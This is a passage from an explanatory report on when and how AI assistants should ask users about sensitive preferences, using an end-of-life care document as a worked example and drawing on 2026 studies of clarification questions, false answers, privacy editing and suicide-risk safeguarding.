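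Reflection may change preferences less than this suggests. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* describes a trial in which researchers encouraged some seriously ill hospital patients to deliberate and made others answer intuitively. The two groups made similar choices about life support across four imagined states of illness. Deliberation could still have helped patients understand or explain their choices, but the result gives an assistant little reason to assume that a longer discussion will improve the answer. It also suggests that thinking alone doesn't change people's choices the way a marked option does.

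Users' satisfaction with the result is a poor test of whether asking changed their preference. In Halpern and colleagues' study, patients were highly satisfied with their planning whichever form they received. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, how much people liked the model didn't predict how far their values moved.

A more informative test would be to record the user's answer before the conversation and ask again some weeks later, without showing them their first answer. If they have returned to that answer, the conversation probably had only a passing influence. If the change has lasted, they may have learned something, but persuasion can also last for weeks. If they can name a reason for the change, such as "I didn't know you could try it for a few days", it is more likely that the conversation clarified their preference, provided the information was correct.

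Developers could test whether the order of information changes users' preferences by randomly assigning 400 undecided users to two versions of an assistant, one that describes the benefits of ventilators first and one that starts with the burdens. If 60% of each group then refuse a ventilator, the order had little effect. If 45% refuse in one group and 75% in the other, the order accounts for the 30-point difference, even if every user feels that they have discovered what they really want.

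A second language model may not be different enough from the first to provide an independent check. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved Rahman and colleagues' participants in nearly the same direction, so agreement between two assistants could reflect a shared influence. A nurse or a plain form would be more independent.

None of these tests can identify a user who is hiding a settled preference, because that user may give the same false answer every time.

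## Deciding whether, when and how to ask

An assistant that doesn't ask about a sensitive preference can't collect a false answer about it. But it may then guess wrong, or give help that is too vague to use, so it needs a way to decide when a question is worth asking. One reasonable procedure has seven steps:

1. Check whether the answer would change the help. If it wouldn't, don't ask.
2. Check whether one reply could serve people with either preference. If it could, give that reply instead of asking.
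3. Otherwise, ask the least revealing question that is enough for the task.
4. Before asking, say why the answer matters and what the assistant will keep.
5. Offer a way to decline that still leaves the user with useful help.
6. Confirm the answer once, without pressing.
7. Let the user correct or delete what the assistant has kept.

No experiment has tested the procedure as a whole, and several of the steps rest mainly on judgment.

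### Whether the answer would change the help

Decision theorists value a question by how much better a person can act after hearing the answer. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) traces this idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 work on when an experiment is worth running. It proposes that people ask for clarification when their best available action could turn out much worse than what they would do if they knew everything relevant. Uncertainty alone isn't a good reason to ask, because some mistakes do little harm. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has no value if it would not change the assistant's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its possible actions.

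If the user in the running example wants to know how many witnesses a care document needs, their wishes about ventilators don't affect the answer. The assistant should ask about those wishes when the draft reaches the section on treatment, because that is when they start to matter.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested a method that asks a question only when the expected improvement justifies it. In a household planning task, it satisfied preferences 13–15% better than a model trained to ask for clarification, while asking about a fifth as many questions. They also found that asking wasn't always efficient when the assistant could act first and be corrected easily afterwards. Users may not correct a draft document, though, even when they can easily change any line. In the trials of advance directives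 with a treatment option already marked, many patients kept whichever option was marked.

Most of this theory assumes that people answer truthfully. *CAPTURE* (2026), which is about assistants that remember preferences, allows for wrong answers. In its model, asking is worthwhile only if the error rate without asking is higher than the error rate of the answers plus the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm of a mistake. Suppose an assistant would guess wrong for 20% of users, while 3% of users would answer falsely. Asking is then worthwhile only if its burden is less than 17% of the harm of a mistake. However, the model assumes that answers are equally likely to be wrong whichever preference a person has. If the preference is sensitive, the 3% who answer falsely may all be people who hold it.

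### What a cover-both answer is worth

A cover-both answer serves people with either preference, so the user doesn't have to say which one is theirs. If someone asks how to discuss end-of-life care with a devout family, the assistant can include one paragraph for a person who wants less treatment than the family expects and another for a person who wants more. But the reply is longer and fits each reader less closely.

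An invented example shows what this can be worth. Suppose 20% of users hold a sensitive preference. Help that matches a user's preference is worth 10 points, mismatched help is worth 0, and an answer that covers both cases is worth 8.5 to everyone. If the assistant asks, 60% of those with the sensitive preference answer truthfully, 25% decline and get the answer that covers both cases, and 15% give a false answer and get mismatched help. All other users answer truthfully.

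| What the assistant does | Holders | Other users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the common preference | 0 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Gives a cover-both answer | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Asks | 8.125 | 10 | 9.625 |

The holders' figure for asking is 0.60 × 10 + 0.25 × 8.5 + 0.15 × 0 = 8.125. Asking has the best average, but compared with giving everyone the cover-both answer, it benefits only non-holders and leaves holders worse off.

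These figures don't include the discomfort of being asked. If being asked lowers every user's satisfaction by one point, asking still has the highest average, at 8.625. If only holders feel the discomfort, each could lose up to 5.6 points before the overall average dropped below 8.5. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction could therefore approve a question that most holders would much rather not be asked.

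The result depends on how good the cover-both answer is. If it were worth less than 8, holders would also gain on average from being asked, before counting any discomfort. Some requests have no good cover-both answer. A user with five separate sensitive choices might need ten alternative paragraphs, and a speech for a family meeting can't argue for both sides.

An assistant can also give the cover-both answer first and mention that the user is welcome to say which part fits. If 60% of holders then do so truthfully and the rest say nothing, holders would average 9.4. Other users would average 9.25 if only half of them replied, making the overall average 9.28. That is lower than with a direct question, but nobody would get less than 8.5. Silence would also reveal very little, because 40% of holders and 50% of other users would be silent. The example assumes that people who aren't asked don't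 volunteer a false answer, which seems likely but would need testing.

An assistant can cover every option even in a medical document, where doctors need one instruction. It can write out each possible instruction, leave them all unmarked, and tell the user to keep one and delete the rest on a private copy. *Proactive Service Agents* describes a similar choice in AQuA, a system for answering ambiguous questions about images. AQuA may infer what the person means, list the possible answers or ask for clarification.

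### A model of when to ask

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse the decision for a user with several related preferences. In their model, users have *n* yes-or-no preferences and belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Each of a user's preferences differs from the group's usual one with probability *p*. The assistant knows these patterns but not which group the user belongs to. It asks about *k* of the preferences and guesses the others. If *B* of its guesses are wrong, the user's benefit is

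U = *n* − *k* − *B*

Each question is therefore as bad for the user as one wrong guess. If the groups are the same size and *p* is low, a single question usually reveals the user's group, and the assistant can guess the rest well. If *p* is close to one half, knowing one preference is little help in predicting the others, and the assistant should not ask.

The assistant may also do best on average by asking nothing when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose *p* is zero and 20% of users belong to the smaller group. An assistant that always assumes the majority's tastes gets all *n* preferences wrong for that 20%, an average loss of 0.2*n*, while asking one question means a loss of 1 for every user. Asking therefore raises the average only if *n* is more than 5. With four preferences, an assistant that maximised the average would never ask, and everyone in the smaller group would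 get the opposite of what they wanted.

Park and colleagues therefore also examine goals that give extra weight to the users who are worst off. They used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counted each person's top two as liked, and treated asking a question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the best average result, but the best number rose to nine and then to all ten as they gave more weight to the worst-off users. In their theoretical model, however, the best number could fall again when the weight became very large. They also found that an assistant concerned with fairness should sometimes mix choices that suit each group, which is a rougher way to serve both.

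The model assumes that every answer is true. That is reasonable for sushi, since few people have a motive to hide a liking for tuna. With a sensitive preference, members of the smaller group may answer as the majority would, and one false answer then leads the assistant to get all *n* preferences wrong. If a share *t* of the smaller group is truthful and *p* is still zero, asking raises the average only if

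0.2 × *n* × *t* > 1

With ten preferences, more than half of the smaller group must tell the truth. Those who don't are worse off than if the assistant had never asked, because they have to answer a question and still get the same wrong result.

False answers also weaken the case for asking more questions to protect a minority. A user who falsely claims to want a ventilator will probably make the same claim about a feeding tube, and the second answer will make the first look more reliable. Park and colleagues acknowledge that questions may burden some people more than others, although their model treats the burden as equal for everyone. For sensitive preferences, the burden is likely to be heaviest for the people the extra questions are meant to help.

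### Asking for less

When the assistant does need an answer, it should ask for no more than the task requires. To draft the treatment section, it needs to know which treatments the user wants. It doesn't need to know their religion, their mother's name or why they disagree with her. To keep the draft private, it may need to know whether other people use the account, but not which of them the user is worried about.

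Some users already reason this way. The students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) considered whether sensitive information was relevant to the task before sharing it, and they thought sharing only part of it was less risky.

Mental health support shows why an assistant can't simply stop asking about people's circumstances. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino participants aged 18 to 24. Many found ChatGPT's advice generic or based on wrong assumptions. For example, it told one participant to open up to a friend, which she said assumed a culture where mental health is easy to talk about. The participants wanted chatbots to ask instead of assuming. One team designed a questionnaire that would save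 a user's ethnicity, immigration history and household dynamics for all later conversations.

When the participants discussed privacy, they mostly worried about friends gossiping, and they said little about what a company could do with such a profile. Jeon and colleagues therefore recommend offering ways to disclose only part of a situation. A user could explain that people around them rarely discuss mental health without naming their community. The user in the running example could say "my family would disagree" and leave out the family's faith. Jeon and colleagues also suggest warning users when a description could expose someone else, such as a parent. The workshop didn't test whether a partial description leads to equally good advice.

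In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) reached a similar compromise for reproductive health. They had five language models fill in a questionnaire about abortion stigma as 627 invented women. One question was whether the woman had withheld information about her abortion from someone close to her. No model answered "never", although 36% of the real women in an earlier study had. The models seemed to treat secrecy as normal for everyone.

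Five reproductive health experts who reviewed the results pointed out that a woman may keep an abortion secret because she values privacy, fears a violent partner, faces legal risk or expects to be judged, and each reason calls for different advice. One expert wanted chatbots to ask many questions before giving advice. Sharma and colleagues agree that a chatbot should ask about safety and trusted support before advising someone whether to tell others. But they recommend asking only what the immediate advice requires, because each follow-up question forces the user to decide again what to disclose. Their recommendation is a judgment based on expert review and earlier research, since no patients used the chatbots in the study.

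Their findings also suggest that, in the end-of-life example, an assistant shouldn't assume that everyone who would refuse a ventilator wants to hide this from their family. Some users would like help telling their family.

### Explaining the question and accepting a refusal

People may disclose something because they misunderstand how it will be protected. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) warns that users may wrongly assume that a chatbot conversation has protections comparable to those of therapy. An assistant can correct this by briefly explaining, before it asks, how the answer will be stored.

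Jeon and colleagues recommend that a chatbot also explain why it wants the information, whether the information is necessary, and how it could affect this reply and later ones. "Doctors will follow this line if you can't speak" helps the user decide whether to answer in a way that "This helps me personalise your experience" doesn't. An assistant that can't tell whether its memory is switched on should say so and tell the user where to check.

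*Value of Information* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should ask for clarification, says in its ethics statement that users should be able to decline a question or continue without answering it. A skip button does little good if the assistant stops helping people who use it. In the invented example, people who declined still got a reply worth 8.5. If that reply were worth only 2, the holders' average would fall from 8.125 to 6.5, and some people who declined would have a reason to lie.

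The example also shows how much it can help to give users a good way to decline. If a third of the holders who misreported had declined instead, the holders' average would have been 8.55, slightly higher than if the assistant hadn't asked. If all of those who misreported had declined, it would have been 9.4. Giving users a good way to decline is a better aim than getting more answers, since pressing reluctant users can produce false ones.

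### Checking what the assistant understood

An assistant may still give a wrong reply after a user answers its questions, and asking can make the user less likely to notice. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing an apartment or arranging to have a smart lock installed. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before replying. Each participant received one correct reply and two that broke a requirement stated in the task. In the lock task, a faulty reply could respect a participant's wish to install the lock themselves but propose a two-week delivery when the deadline was one week.

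| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they were more likely to miss a mistake when it was in a part of the reply the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of replies with such a mistake, compared with 43% of replies with a mistake elsewhere.

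The questions also made the replies fit people's preferences better, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people checked less because they felt understood or because the reply suited them. The tasks weren't sensitive either. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a user who approves a whole document has confirmed the ventilator section. The assistant should show that section separately, next to the user's own words, and ask whether the two mean the same thing. If the user says yes or doesn't want to discuss it further, the assistant should move on.

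### Editing the record afterwards

Users may notice only at the end of a conversation how much they have revealed. *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) tested whether users would remove identifying details if they had the chance. A chatbot interviewed 188 people in the United States about using AI in job interviews, including whether they had hidden that use. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group submitted the conversation as it was, and another could edit it freely first. The third could also edit freely, but with an AI that highlighted identifying details and offered to replace each with either a label such as "[Time2]" or a vaguer phrase, such as "local school district" instead of the district's name.

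Participants who received AI suggestions removed 41.2% of the identifying details, while free editing increased the number of details by 2.6% because some people added to their answers. The number of details fell for 71.2% of participants in the AI-aided group and 22.6% in the free-editing group.

The changes didn't noticeably harm the interviews. On a scale from 0 to 8 for relevance, clarity and detail, answers averaged 4.95 with AI suggestions, 5.24 with free editing and 4.92 with no editing, and the differences weren't statistically significant. A language model scored the answers, so it may have missed a loss of quality that a researcher would care about.

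Participants in the two editing groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, although only one group had become harder to identify. Li and colleagues conclude that free editing can create a false sense of safety. An assistant that merely tells users they can edit their memories may do the same. The quarter of participants who had revealed the most removed only 36% of it, compared with 62% for the quarter who had revealed the least.

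The topic was only mildly sensitive, and the method has two limits that matter more for an assistant. The editing happened after OpenAI's models had processed the whole interview, so it could protect people from later readers but not from the company running the model. It also targeted names, dates and places, so removing the mother's name and the hospital from the end-of-life conversation would still leave the user's wish to refuse a ventilator stored in an account under the user's own name.

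Before saving a sensitive wish to memory, the assistant could offer to save a vaguer version or nothing at all. For example, it could offer "Has drafted a care document" in place of "Would refuse a ventilator and doesn't want their mother to know". If the user later deletes the wish, the assistant should delete every copy it controls, since current products often store the chat and the memory separately.

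### The end-of-life conversation, step by step

The table shows how an assistant might follow the procedure with the user in the running example, assuming that the assistant's statements about storage are true.

| Point in the conversation | What the assistant could say | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for help with a care document | "Let's start with who should decide for you if you can't. That part doesn't depend on which treatments you want." | Judgment, based on the theory of when information is useful |
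| The draft reaches ventilators | "I can write out every option and leave them all unmarked, so you can choose on your own copy. Or you can tell me your choice and I'll write only that." | Experiments on marked forms support leaving the options unmarked. Offering a private choice is judgment |
| The user would like the assistant to write it | "Doctors would follow this line if you couldn't speak. Your answer will stay in this chat, and anyone who can open your account can read it." | Experiments show a small average benefit from promises of confidentiality. A warning like this one is judgment |
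| The assistant asks | "Would you want a ventilator for as long as it keeps you alive, for a limited time, or not at all? You can also leave this blank or tell me you haven't decided." | Experiments on face-saving answer options, though they concerned past behaviour. The ways to decline are judgment |
| The user replies, "Not on machines forever" | "That could still allow a few days on one if doctors expected you to recover. Should the document allow that, rule it out, or leave it open?" | Experiments show that people overlook mistakes after answering questions. This particular check is untested |
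| The user has approved the line | "I can save a note that you've drafted a care document, without your choice in it, or save nothing. You can also delete this chat." | An experiment on suggested edits to interviews. Applying it to memory is judgment |

The assistant doesn't use a forgiving introduction, which has little experimental support and could suggest an answer to someone undecided. It also never asks about the family. If the user mentions them, the assistant can offer to help the user tell them or keep the document private.

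A user who takes the unmarked version discloses nothing about ventilators, but might forget to fill in that section later. The assistant should therefore explain that if the section is still unmarked when it is needed, doctors and relatives may have to decide. It can give every user this reminder, so that the reminder doesn't hint at what the assistant thinks the user wants.

### When safety depends on the answer

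High stakes make a false answer more harmful, which weakens the case for insisting on an answer. Suppose mismatched help in the invented example is worth −40 instead of 0. If the assistant asks, holders average only about 2.1, and the overall average falls to 8.4, just below the 8.5 from a cover-both answer. Giving everyone the safe cover-both answer is then better than relying on each person's honesty.

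An assistant can give many safety warnings without first asking for personal details. For example, sildenafil, a drug for erection problems, can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure when combined with nitrates, which some people take for heart disease. The assistant can give this warning to anyone who asks about sildenafil, without asking about their heart or their sex life.

The exception is when no reply is safe for everyone. An assistant can't suggest a dose of a strong painkiller without knowing what else the person has taken, including alcohol and illegal drugs. It should ask directly and explain the danger. If the person declines, it should withhold the dose, give the general warnings and suggest a pharmacist or doctor. The person then gets less help because suggesting a dose would be dangerous, not because the assistant wants more information. Sharma and colleagues likewise recommend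 referring people to human help when there is coercion, surveillance, acute distress or medical risk.

Waiting for the user to raise the subject can also be dangerous when the user may be suicidal. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) says that the organisation that accredits US healthcare providers requires mental health services to screen everyone aged 12 or older for suicidal thoughts. General-purpose assistants don't routinely screen users, so they have to notice when to ask.

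Peart and colleagues tested how well six models did this. With three mental health support workers, they wrote conversations about everyday tasks in which a user also revealed five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep and withdrawal from friends. All five signs came in one message in some conversations and were spread over 21 messages in others. Two of the support workers decided how strongly an assistant should respond, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task.

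GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met this standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did better, at 68–97% and 59–87%. The researchers tested the models without the instructions and safety filters that companies add to their products, so the products may behave differently.

To do better, an assistant has to combine hints the user never meant as a disclosure, which is otherwise good to avoid. It can limit the intrusion by using the hints only to decide whether to ask or offer support, and by not saving a conclusion such as "depressed" for later conversations.

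An assistant should not treat a reassuring answer as proof that the user is safe. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. An assistant that is worried enough to ask should therefore also say where to get help, whatever the user answers.

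Refusing a ventilator is not in itself a sign of suicidal intent. If the assistant responded to "not on machines forever" with a crisis line number, the user would learn that honest answers cause trouble. But if the user also wrote that they had stopped eating and saw no reason to go on living, the assistant should pause work on the document and ask plainly whether they were thinking of killing themselves.
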